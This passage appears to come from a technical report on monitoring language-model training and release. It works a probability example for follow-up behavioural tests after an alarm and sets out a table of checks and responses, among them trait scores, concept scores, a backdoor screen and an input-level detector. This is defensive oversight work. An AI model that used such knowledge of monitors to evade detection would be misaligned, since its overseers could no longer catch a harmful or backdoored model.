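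A second test can greatly change the probability that a flagged model is bad. Suppose that probability was 0.1% before the alarm and 5% after it, and that a behavioural test misses 10% of bad models and wrongly fails 1% of sound ones. If the model fails the test, the probability rises to about 82%. If it passes, the probability falls to about 0.5%, which is still five times what it was before the alarm. These figures hold only if the two tests make their mistakes for different reasons, so a second activation statistic is a poor choice for the follow-up test.

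Before training starts, the developer should choose a fixed probe set, collect the same statistics from earlier successful runs, and write down each threshold with the response it triggers. The responses below are based on the evidence on each kind of fault, but nobody has tested the procedure as a whole.

| When | Check | Result | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, every step | Loss and gradient norm | Brief spike that recovers | Do nothing |
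| | | Loss stays well above normal | Stop and return to an earlier checkpoint |
| Pretraining, every checkpoint | Token cosine, attention logits, rounding error in the output logits | Unusual value, normal loss | Keep an extra checkpoint and compare with the same step of a successful run |
| | Token cosine | Near 1 for almost all pairs after early training, with a loss no better than token frequencies give | Stop and check the skip connections |
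| | Sink rate and massive activations | Changed size or number, normal loss | Do nothing |
| | | Extreme values on ordinary words or in new channels | Compare with a reference model of the same design |
| Fine-tuning, every few steps | Held-out loss on general text | Rises beyond its normal variation | Test the abilities that matter, and stop if the loss of ability is unacceptable |
| | Effective rank or RankMe | Changes while the held-out loss does not | Do nothing |
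| | Trait scores, calibrated for this setting | Alarm | Run the full behavioural test on that checkpoint |
| Before release | Short behavioural test | Clearly harmful answers | Hold the release and test further |
| | Concept scores | Alarm | Compare with harmless fine-tunes of the same base, and test behaviour if the difference remains |
| | Backdoor screen, if outsiders supplied the model or data | Suspicious word or topic | Put it in prompts and examine the answers |
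| | All activation tests | No alarm | Run the planned behavioural tests in full |
| In use | Input-level detector | Flagged request | Review the request and answer, and test the model further if the answer is harmful |
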